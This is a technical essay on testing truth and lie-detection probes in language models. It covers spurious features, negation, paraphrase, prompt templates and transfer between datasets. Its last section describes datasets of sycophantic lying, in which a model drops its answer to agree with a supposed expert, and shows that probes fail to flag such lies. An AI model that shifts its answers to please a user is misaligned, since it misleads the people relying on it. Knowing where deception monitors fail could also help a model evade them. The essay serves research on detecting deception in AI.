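The same audit works on the test data for a label-free probe, but the features should come from the text that varies from pair to pair. In a contrast pair that ends in "Yes" and "No", that text is the claim, which is the same in both copies. The researcher would compute the six features from it and check how well they predict whether the right answer is "yes". If their AUROC is 0.7, a probe that combines them with the answer word could reach a similar score without tracking truth.

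Some contrast pairs use two free-text answers, one correct and one incorrect. In pairs from TruthfulQA, the two answers would tend to differ in negation as well as truth. If the researcher randomly assigned the correct answer to either side of the pair, normalisation wouldn't remove this difference, so CCS could reach a low loss by following either negation or truth.

Pruning training data is less useful for an unsupervised probe than for a supervised one. A supervised probe learns a surface feature because it helps predict the labels, and pruning removes that correlation. An unsupervised probe tends to learn whatever is salient, such as whether a prompt contains "Banana" or "Shed". If half of the true claims and half of the false ones contain "not", the word doesn't predict truth, but its presence still varies as much as possible across the claims, so an unsupervised probe can still learn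 it.

Marks and Tegmark's city statements show the same problem. When the researchers read activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the directions of greatest variance sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as "China", regardless of truth. To keep an unsupervised probe from learning a feature, researchers would have to reduce the feature's variance, for instance by training only on claims without negations. Balancing the feature across labels still helps in the test data, where a probe that learned the feature instead of truth would score near 50 per cent.

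The researcher can also train the six-feature classifier to predict the probe's answers instead of the correct ones. If the features predict the truth with an AUROC of 0.6 on labelled data but predict the probe's answers with an AUROC of 0.9, the probe's answers are much more closely related to wording than the truth is, which suggests that the probe follows the wording. Training on the probe's answers requires no truth labels, so the researcher could run this check on questions that nobody can answer, where the probe is supposed to be useful.

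### Negation that belongs in the answer

Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often appropriate in TruthfulQA, since the correct response to a misconception may be to deny it. Removing answers that use negation could make the dataset less representative of the task. A good probe must also respond to "not", because it changes a statement's meaning.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious feature by how they affect the label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Exclamation marks have a low probability of both, so a researcher can add or remove them and check that the probe's output stays the same. "Not" has a high probability of necessity but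 a low probability of sufficiency. Removing it should change the output, so the researcher should keep it in both statements and vary whether they are true, as in "Paris is not in Vietnam" and "Paris is not in France".

Holding one feature fixed means changing another, which may introduce other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested a classifier on sentence pairs that share most of their words, but where neither sentence follows from the other. It scored 56.2 per cent on one such dataset and 93.6 per cent on another. The first dataset also required understanding constructions that were rare in the training data, so word overlap alone can't explain the low score.

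Negation can also predict different labels in different datasets. In FEVER, 83 per cent of the uses of "did not" in the training claims are in claims labelled "refuted", whereas in TruthfulQA negation usually marks the correct answer. Testing on both datasets with a fixed sign would therefore reveal a probe that followed negation, because it would usually be right on one and wrong on the other. A simpler precaution is to include both affirmative and negated statements in every test set, since *Truth is Universal* (2024) found a direction in language models that points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

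### Features missing from the list

An audit controls only for the features it measures. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) checked datasets for detecting fabricated answers by measuring the word similarity between correct and fabricated answers. This measure alone had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval but about 0.50 on HaluBench, which they treated as free of the problem. But Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA, and that their own six features had an AUROC of 0.971 on those examples.

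Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested probes on 500 examples from HaluBench. Supervised probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.91, while label-free methods stayed near chance. If those examples resemble the whole benchmark, part of the supervised probes' score may come from answer length. The label-free methods apparently did not pick up on answer length, so an unsupervised method will not necessarily exploit a surface feature that predicts the labels.

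An audit can also miss clues that require combining two parts of the text. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets with trivial patterns that no classifier could detect from only one part of the input. The number comparisons are a milder example, because word positions predict truth in the "larger" statements even though word frequencies don't.

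Balancing a dataset on more features helps, but only up to a point. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a toy example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, yet a classifier can memorise the four word pairs without learning what "not" means. It would then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every word pair as well would prevent this shortcut, but balancing every possible combination of words would leave nothing to learn the labels from. Similarly, the truth of "Paris is in France" depends on the combination of city and country, so a dataset in which no combination of words predicted truth could not contain ordinary facts.

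### Simple templates and ordinary text

Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements so that a probe's errors would not merely reflect what the model doesn't know. They acknowledge that these statements can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief.

A probe that succeeds on templated statements may also fail on other kinds of text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a supervised probe trained on the city and translation statements can struggle in chat settings. The chat format alone may not be the cause, because *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a similar probe still separated true from false on held-out statements from the same collection in a chat format, although the scores shifted. But the study cautions that on plausible falsehoods, such as beliefs from an earlier era, the probe may track coherence or likelihood.

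Tests on isolated sentences also can't show whether a probe tracks the truth of a statement or the reliability of the text around it. The two are correlated when true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on such data, and it learned to separate true from false because this helped it predict the text that followed. To tell which one a probe tracks, a researcher would need true statements in mostly false passages and false statements in mostly true ones.

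Controlled data can also make an unsupervised method look better than it is. When every statement in a dataset has the same form and topic, few features other than truth vary. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements in such datasets separated along the top two principal components, which makes the task easy for a PCA probe trained on them. Training the probe on text with ordinary variation and using the controlled statements only for testing removes this advantage.

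## Negation, paraphrase and other held-out transformations

Besides balancing a dataset, a researcher can test a probe by rewriting a statement with a known label so that its truth value stays the same or changes in a known way. If the probe tracks truth, its output should change only when the truth value does.

### The response a truth probe should give

| Rewriting | "Paris is in France" becomes | Correct answer |
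|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | France is the country where Paris lies. | Still true |
| Typo | Paris is in Frnace. | Still true |
| Unusual word order | In France, Paris is. | Still true |
| Translation | Paris liegt in Frankreich. | Still true |
| Added instruction | Is the following correct? Paris is in France. | Still true |
| Negation | Paris is not in France. | False |
| "And" with a false claim | Paris is in France and gold is a gas. | False |
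| "Or" with a false claim | Paris is in France or gold is a gas. | True |

A researcher testing a probe on paraphrases and negations needs to measure its accuracy on the rewritten statements, as well as whether its answer stays the same or flips as it should. A probe that rates every statement true will keep its answer after every paraphrase, and one that rates a statement true whenever it lacks the word "not" will flip its answer after every negation. On a balanced dataset, both probes are right half the time.

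A probe can also be equally accurate on statements and their paraphrases while changing its answer on many of them. If it is right on 90 per cent of each set, its errors may fall on the same statements in both or on entirely different ones, in which case its answer changed for a fifth of the statements. Reporting the share of changed answers next to the two accuracies would show the difference.

The type of transformation used to test a probe has to be absent from its training data. If a probe trains on both affirmative and negated statements, success on negations shows only that some direction fits both kinds. It gives little evidence about how the probe would handle a transformation it wasn't trained on, and people who want to use the probe on new questions can't list all the transformations in advance. The researcher must also choose the probe's sign on the original statements and keep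 it for the negations, because choosing it again would give a perfect score to a probe that labeled every negation incorrectly.

### Negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probes for LLaMA 30b, a language model with 33 billion parameters, and tested them on negation using Azaria and Mitchell's collection of true and false statements. The probes are small neural networks with several layers, so they can draw curved boundaries as well as straight ones. For each test, Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on affirmative statements about other topics. They then tested them on statements about scientific facts or companies, first in their original form and then negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

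| Layer of LLaMA 30b | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 72% | 56% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 77% | 46% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 74% | 43% |

Five of the six accuracies on negated statements are below 50 per cent. A probe that ignored "not" and scored 82 per cent on the facts would score about 18 per cent on their negations. The actual accuracy of 37 per cent is between that and chance, so the probes seem to have responded to the negation, but only weakly or inconsistently.

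Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other of the two topics. Accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent on negated facts and between 57 and 63 per cent on negated companies. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. The original training labels did not prevent this because every label fitted both truth and the other feature.

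### A general direction and one that flips

*Truth is Universal* explains such failures by decomposing the activations into two truth directions. It approximates the activation φ of a statement as

φ ≈ μ + τ·g + τ·p·h

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction g points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-dependent direction h points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

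The researchers estimated the directions g and h from labelled statements on several topics and tested them on a topic they had left out. In the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B, scores along g had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Scores along h had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. They also found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral families.

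A linear probe with direction θ scores a true statement above the average for its group by

θ·g + p(θ·h)

and scores a false one below the average by the same amount. Call this quantity the margin. If the probe's overlap with the general direction, θ·g, is 1 and its overlap with the polarity-dependent direction, θ·h, is 2, the margin is 1 + 2 = 3 for affirmative statements and 1 − 2 = −1 for negated ones. The negative margin means that the probe ranks false negations above true ones.

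| Overlap with g | Overlap with h | Margin, affirmative | Margin, negated | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.08 |

The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. Under this assumption, all four probes have an AUROC above 0.999 on affirmative statements, so no number of affirmative test items would distinguish them. Training on affirmative statements can't separate the two directions either, because p is always +1 there and the activations contain only the sum g + h.

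A probe that follows g perfectly can still make errors, because μ differs between groups and a threshold learned on one group may not suit another. In one test of a supervised classifier built on g, almost all of the roughly 200 city statements it got wrong were false ones it had rated true, yet the AUROC along g on those statements was 1. An accuracy near 50 per cent on negations may therefore mean the threshold has shifted, whereas an AUROC near 0 means the ranking has reversed.

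The paper also gives a reason to doubt that an unsupervised method would find g without contrast pairs. In data with both polarities, two principal components close to g and h accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance that remained after the researchers removed differences between topics and averaged over statements with the same label, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in the raw activations. A method that looks for the most prominent feature of unpaired statements would therefore have many stronger candidates.

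### Negation from layer to layer

*Truth is Universal* analyzes one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a supervised linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on data that included the negated versions of those statements.

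From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning that they ranked almost every false negated statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, they ranked negated statements well too. Testing only on affirmative statements would therefore have made layers 5 and 20 look equally suitable for reading truth.

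The two-direction account predicts this pattern. A probe that runs from the average false affirmative statement to the average true one points along g + h. If g and h are perpendicular, as they roughly are in *Truth is Universal*, the probe's dot product with each is that direction's squared length. Its margin on negated statements is then the squared length of g minus that of h, so the probe reverses on them whenever h is longer than g.

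Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction, which is proportional to its squared length in balanced data:

| Layer | Share along g | Share along h | Predicted ranking of negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Near chance |
| 16 | Larger than h | Shrinking | Correct |

*Truth is Universal* analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. The algebra still holds at each layer, but the sizes of g and h change.

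This can't fully explain the earlier failures. Levinstein and Herrmann read the last, fourth-from-last and eighth-from-last of 60 layers, where the general direction should have been dominant if LLaMA 30b resembled the newer model. They also used an older model, a nonlinear probe and the activation at the word before the full stop, and any of these differences could have contributed to the failures.

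Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the model more than the probe. They trained four kinds of supervised probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested each on the negated statements about the same topic, in eight models of increasing ability:

| Models | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
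| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the choice of probe made little difference, which supports their view. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that ranked negations slightly better than chance would pass. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equal in the instruct version and where transfer to negation could easily succeed or fail. Repeating the test at every layer would show whether the Llama-2 models lack a general truth direction or only form one at a different depth.

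### Negation inside the contrast pair

The experiments above used supervised probes. For CCS, the effect of negation depends on how the researcher builds the contrast pairs. One option is to pair a statement with its own negation, such as "The earth is flat" with "The earth is not flat". If the affirmative statement has truth value τ, its negation has truth value −τ, and after normalisation the two activations are

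τ·g + τ·h for the statement, and −τ·g + τ·h for its negation.

Their difference is 2τ·g and their sum is 2τ·h. A PCA probe is fitted to the differences, so the polarity-dependent direction h drops out. A CCS probe can pick up h, but its loss penalizes this, because any overlap with h keeps the two probabilities from summing to one. For example, the earlier probe with overlaps of 1 with g and 2 with h, and a constant of zero, scores a true affirmative statement at 3 and its negation at 1. The sigmoid function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73, which sum to 1.68, so the consistency term is about 0.47. A probe that follows only g would have no such penalty.

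In this idealised case, pairing statements with their negations keeps a linear probe from classifying negations backwards. But negations are then part of the training data, so accuracy on them no longer tests a held-out change. To keep negation held out, a researcher can train on affirmative claims completed with "Yes" and "No", then test on negated claims. All the training claims then have p = +1, so the loss does not distinguish g from h.

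Levinstein and Herrmann used pairs of statements and negations from the facts and companies datasets, and their CCS probes failed anyway. The probes reached very low losses, with an accuracy of 50 to 57 per cent, where 50 is the minimum because the better sign counts:

| Layer of LLaMA 30b | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
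| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 57% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

In two of these layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. They rated nearly every affirmative statement true and nearly every negated one false, although only about half of each were true. Such a probe has a low loss because it rates exactly one statement in each pair true. Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the activations to prevent this, but that did not help.

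The probe's architecture may be the reason. After normalisation, both groups average zero along every direction, so a linear probe could hardly separate nearly all of one group from nearly all of the other. The reported probes had a hidden layer of 100 neurons and could use other differences between the groups, such as the spread of their activations. That would not explain the result at the eighth-from-last layer, where the probe found some other feature unrelated to truth. The safest precaution is to check a CCS probe's average output separately for affirmative and negated statements, which requires no labels.

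*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* tests whether CCS probes respond to the meaning of "not". It uses pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe, such as a stereotype and its denial. Each is completed with "Yes" and with "No", which gives four probe outputs per pair. One of its measures, the Contradiction Index, is

p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

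The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe outputs 0.85 and 0.88 for "Yes" on the two statements, and 0.15 and 0.12 for "No", the index is 0.77. If it outputs 0.92 and 0.14 for "Yes", and 0.08 and 0.86 for "No", the index is 0.20.

In the negation dataset, "not" occurs in 53 per cent of harmful statements and 48 per cent of safe ones, so a detector of "not" could separate them with only about 53 per cent accuracy. For a control set, the researchers replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". If the probes only registered an extra token, their results should change little. In the larger models, the Contradiction Index differed by an average of 0.32 between the datasets with and without "not", but by only 0.07 between the negation dataset and one that also contained reworded opposites.

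This is good evidence that the probes' outputs depend on the word "not" and not just on the presence of an extra token. It is weaker evidence that the probes track truth, because the labels are "harmful" and "safe", and a probe that tracked hostility or social acceptability would also do well. The probes also trained on both members of each pair, so negation was not held out, and the analysis included only layers with a separation accuracy of at least 62.5 per cent.

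A probe could classify negated statements perfectly and still track something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a probe that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed. If every test statement concerns a well-known fact, this probe will classify both the statements and their negations correctly.

### "And", "or" and counting

Classifying a compound statement correctly requires recognising how its parts are joined as well as the parts themselves. "Paris is in France and gold is a gas" joins a true claim to a false one, so it is false, but replacing "and" with "or" makes it true.

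Separate AUROC scores for "and" and "or" statements can miss a probe that ignores the difference between the two words. Suppose a probe just counts the true claims in a sentence, whichever word joins them. True "and" statements contain two true claims, and false ones contain one or none. True "or" statements contain at least one true claim, and false ones contain none. Within each dataset, the probe therefore scores every true statement above every false one, so its AUROC is 1 on both.

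Applying one fixed threshold to both "and" and "or" statements reveals a probe that only counts true claims. In most of the "or" datasets in *Truth is Universal*, at most one of the two claims is true. In the "and" datasets, each claim is true with probability 0.71. A counting probe that requires two true claims would get every "and" statement right but rate all those "or" statements false, for an accuracy of 50 per cent on them. If it required only one, it would get all those "or" statements right but only 59 per cent of the "and" statements. A more direct test would compare sentences with one true and one false claim that differ only in the connecting word.

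Bao and colleagues trained supervised probes on single statements from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on compounds joined by "and" or "or". All the probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on both kinds of compound, and on three topics they did notably better with "and" than with "or". But the study calculated AUROC separately for each kind, so a probe that only counted the true parts of a compound would also have passed. *Truth is Universal* also compared accuracies, which is a stricter test. Its classifier, trained only on affirmative and negated statements, was more accurate than CCS on both kinds of compound. Training on negations as well as affirmative statements also improved the separation of true and false compounds, while adding compounds to the training data helped only marginally.

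Poulis and colleagues extended the test to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes trained on simple city facts transferred well to negations and "and" statements at layer 25 but poorly to counting statements. A probe trained on the counting task itself had an AUROC of about 1 when the list had two cities, perhaps because the model can check two facts without counting. The AUROC fell sharply with three cities and was 0.82 with five. A probe trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city version.

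Performance declined similarly on arithmetic. Probes could tell correct from incorrect sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but did much worse with two or three. A probe trained on two-operation sums had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation sums.

These probes are supervised, and some were trained on the same task they failed. A label-free linear probe would probably not do better on the same activations. But Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could itself answer the questions. If it can't count the German cities, its activations contain no right answer for a probe to find. The harder statements are also longer, so length could account for part of the decline.

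At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on affirmative, negated and "and" statements about cities, which counts against a surface explanation. With an average that high, none of the three AUROCs can have been far below 0.9. The sums share almost no words with the city statements and contain neither "not" nor "and", so the probe can't have relied on any of those words.

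### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made statements look unfamiliar without changing their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation at several strengths, reordered sentences, as in "Much to learn, you still have", and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match.

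Unlike the researchers who tested negation, they did not keep a trained probe unchanged. They trained a new supervised probe on each altered dataset and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. This answers a different question:

| Unchanged probe on altered statements | New probe trained on altered statements | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | None |
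| Fails | Succeeds | The original probe learned a direction that does not carry over |
| Fails | Fails | The model's activations no longer separate true from false clearly |

The new probe must be supervised for this comparison. A new CCS probe could fail because the alteration made another feature more salient, even if a probe trained with labels could still detect truth easily.

Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to each token. Less expected text has a higher perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. They fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity, so a negative slope means that true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar.

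On the original version of Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, two kinds of probe and a method that asks the model directly all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All three deteriorated as perplexity rose. The slope was −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a nonlinear one and −0.64 for asking the model. A comparison across datasets gave these slopes for the nonlinear probe:

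| Dataset | Slope |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | −1.76 |
| OpenBookQA (questions that often need some reasoning) | −0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.47 |
| Simple true/false statements | −0.43 |

The sizes of these slopes are hard to interpret. The paper gives two values for the nonlinear probe on the simple statements, −0.46 and −0.43, and in another comparison it gives −0.53 for the full MMLU dataset. It also describes the slopes as standardised, but in a regression with one predictor, a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and can't be below −1, so −1.76 must be on another scale. The downward trend appears with every dataset and method, but the ranking of datasets is much less certain.

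Haller and colleagues also repeated the MMLU analysis using only the questions the model answered correctly. The AUROC started higher but fell at a similar rate, so the decline did not come only from questions the model could not answer.

Negation hardly affected the AUROC of the nonlinear probes. These probes were trained on negated statements, so the result fits the second row of the table above, where the activations distinguish true from false negations but a probe trained on affirmative statements may read them along the wrong direction. Levinstein and Herrmann came close to testing this when they expanded their training data, but they did not include negated statements from the test topic.

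Translation had the opposite pattern. It did not measurably raise perplexity, but it reduced AUROC more than other changes did at a similar perplexity. This seems to conflict with *Truth is Universal*, which found that a classifier trained on English statements was only a few percentage points less accurate on German ones. If a probe trained on English works on German statements without retraining, their activations must still contain the information it uses. Translation quality may partly explain the difference. *Truth is Universal* used translations that a native German speaker on the research team had checked by hand. Haller and colleagues used a different machine translation model, and a mistranslated statement may no longer match its label. The target languages also differed. Testing both kinds of probe on the same checked translations would settle whether the translations explain the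 conflicting results.

Haller and colleagues left out paraphrase because rewordings that preserve meaning and are unfamiliar enough are difficult to generate automatically. The effects of typos and scrambled clauses have therefore been measured better than those of rewording, although users are more likely to reword a question. Someone testing an unsupervised probe could write several rewordings of a few hundred statements by hand, have a second person check the labels, and count how often the probe, without retraining, classifies rewordings of the same statement differently.

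### Prompts and instructions

Building contrast pairs requires choosing a template, such as "Is the following true?" or "Q: ... A: ...". The choice should not affect a probe that tracks truth. In the original CCS experiments, Burns and colleagues found that CCS's accuracy varied less between templates than the model's zero-shot accuracy did. But Farquhar and colleagues later found that adding an instruction to TruthfulQA prompts changed the accuracy of unsupervised methods, even without an inserted distractor.

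The two results are compatible. The first compares CCS with the model's own answers, which were very sensitive to wording, so doing better than them is a modest standard. The TruthfulQA result is also ambiguous, because many of the dataset's questions invite a common misconception, and an instruction can change whether the model treats a statement as something people say or as a claim about the world. So the change in accuracy may reflect a change in the activations rather than a weakness in the probe.

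Probes usually read at the end of the prompt, so changes there need particular attention. According to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, the accuracy of CCS on GPT-J, one of the models in the original experiments, depends heavily on the last tokens of the input, especially in the last layers. A researcher who compares two templates with different endings is therefore changing both the general wording of the prompt and the tokens where the probe reads.

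Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on prompts that began "Is the following correct?" and ended "Answer:". For simple city facts, negations and "and" statements, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing the word "Answer" brought the direction close to the plain-statement one again, so the opening question alone did not cause the shift.

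Probes with different directions can still give the same answers, because activations have thousands of entries and even two nearly perpendicular directions can separate the same statements. Poulis and colleagues therefore also tested the plain-statement probes, unchanged, on the prompts with the instruction. AUROC dropped sharply in certain layers for affirmative and negated city statements and was consistently much lower for the counting tasks. It fell less for arithmetic.

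Probes trained with an instruction in the prompt sometimes transferred better. Probes trained on two-operation sums did poorly on city statements with the plain template, but their average AUROC on the simple city tasks was 0.96 when any of three instructions appeared in both the training and test prompts. A meaningless opening, "Green table running bright", changed the probe's direction less than the instructions did and did not bring this improvement, so the instruction's content seems to matter, not just the extra text. To test whether a probe withstands a change of template, researchers should keep the probe and its threshold fixed and report the result for each template separately.

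## Transfer to new datasets and to contexts that invite false answers

In a transfer test, the researcher trains a probe on one dataset, such as film reviews, and tests it unchanged on another, such as yes-no questions about a passage. This changes nearly everything at once, whereas rewriting a statement changes only one thing about it. A quirk of wording that predicts the right answer in film reviews is unlikely to predict it in the passage questions too, so a probe that relies on the quirk should fail on them.

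### The transfer matrix

To run every transfer test, the researcher trains a probe on each dataset and tests each probe on all the datasets. The results form a matrix with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. With ten datasets, the ten diagonal cells are ordinary tests on held-out items from the training dataset, and the other 90 are transfer tests. The difference between a cell and the diagonal cell in its column is the accuracy lost by training on a different dataset.

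A probe has a direction, a threshold and a sign, and a strict transfer test keeps all three fixed. Resetting any of them on the test dataset, or target, makes the test easier. In their transfer matrix for CCS, Burns and colleagues reset the threshold by normalising each dataset separately. They also reset the sign, as described earlier, by choosing whichever one gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

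Normalising the target separately also replaces the threshold. A CCS probe answers "yes" when the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p(x+) is larger than p(x−). The constant b is the same in both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Leaving aside a rescaling of the activations, the condition for "yes" becomes

θ·[φ(x+) − φ(x−)] > θ·(μ+ − μ−)

where μ+ and μ− are the means of the target's "Yes" and "No" copies. The right-hand side is the target's own average, so only the direction θ comes from the training dataset.

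Computing these means requires no labels, so someone with a batch of unanswered questions could do the same. But the average is a good threshold only if about half the answers are "yes", as in the balanced datasets Burns and colleagues used. Suppose truth moves the left-hand side up or down by 2, and everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. With balanced answers, the probe is right 98 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the answers are "yes", the average, and therefore the threshold, rises to 1.6. The typical "yes" question is then only 0.4 above the threshold, and accuracy falls to 69 per cent.

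Choosing the sign does take labels, and it would hide a probe that is right on reviews and backwards on passages.

### One direction for ten datasets

The ten datasets cover sentiment, topics, story endings, common sense, questions about a passage, and whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over five models, CCS probes trained on Amazon product reviews had a transfer accuracy of 71.8 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues suspect that Amazon reviews make good training data because right and wrong answers differ especially clearly in easy tasks. Many training datasets gave similar results, and probes trained on film reviews transferred about as well as those trained on DBpedia topic labels.

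Burns and colleagues also trained one probe on all ten datasets together. It averaged 71.5 per cent, so a single direction did about as well as ten separate ones.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" raises the concern that the probe might learn something specific to each dataset, such as which of the two answers is right more often. Transfer between datasets with different answer words, such as "Yes" and "No" in one and "Positive" and "Negative" in the other, is evidence against this. The paper concludes that models may have a task-independent representation related to truth, and that CCS may approximately find it.

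The models do seem to have a direction that works across many tasks, but the evidence that it represents truth is weaker, because the tasks may have something else in common that the direction could represent instead.

### Features that datasets share

Transfer rules out features that predict the right answer in only one dataset, but not features other than truth that predict it in all of them. In the sentiment and topic datasets, the right answer is the word that fits the text, such as "positive" after an enthusiastic review or "company" after a description of a firm. In the story dataset, it is the more plausible ending. A probe could therefore do well across much of the matrix by measuring how well an answer fits the preceding text.

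A dataset in which the fitting or expected answer is false would expose such a probe, but an eleventh dataset like the first ten would not. Transfer to negated statements, discussed in the previous section, is therefore more informative than transfer between two sets of reviews.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built a matrix that includes such cases. The results are evidence about which directions a model's activations contain, and a label-free linear probe has to choose among the same directions. They do not measure how well CCS transfers, because the probes in the paper are supervised.

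The matrix starts with five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true or acceptable item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

A language model wrote the true claims and their false versions for every set except the ethical one. Some false versions add a "not", while others change a quantity or substitute wrong information. This variety makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting one kind of edit.

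Two further datasets separate truth from what the conversation encourages. For sycophantic lying, the researchers first recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. The response counts as a "lie" if the model drops its first answer and adopts the expert's. In the matching honest case, the expert favours the model's first answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe that only detects agreement can't tell them apart.

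The expectation-inverted set puts true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A true statement breaks this instruction, and Ying and colleagues label it a lie.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. The probes' direction and sign carried over, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold. But on the two sets of lies, AUROC was only about 0.55. Earlier probes tested for comparison, including one trained with CCS, also failed on these two sets.

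The expectation-inverted labels reverse literal truth, so a perfect truth probe would have an AUROC of 0 on them, and the researchers would count that as a total failure. A value near 0.5 is worse than 0 for the view that the probes track truth, because it means they no longer separated true from false in either direction. The failure in the reverse transfer looks more like a matter of labelling, since a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, as one would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

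The sycophancy result may also have arisen because the expert's answer sometimes persuaded the model. The model changed its answer to match the expert's in only 8.5 per cent of cases, mostly when it had not been confident at first. If it was persuaded, its second answer was sincere, and a probe for the model's own estimate of truth should not flag it. Keeping only questions the model had first answered correctly gave similar results, but the model may have been unsure of some of those answers too.

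Transfer also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth, with a stronger penalty on large weights, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the version further trained as a chatbot. A probe that passed on a base model would need retesting after any further training.

### Reading a failed transfer

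Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. A single direction therefore worked for all the datasets, although training on just one of them usually failed to find it.

What they call a domain-general truth direction can't be a direction for literal truth, because it has to put true statements above false ones in the ordinary sets and below them after the dishonest instruction. It must therefore reflect some combination of truth and instruction, like the exclusive-or features in the "Banana" experiments.

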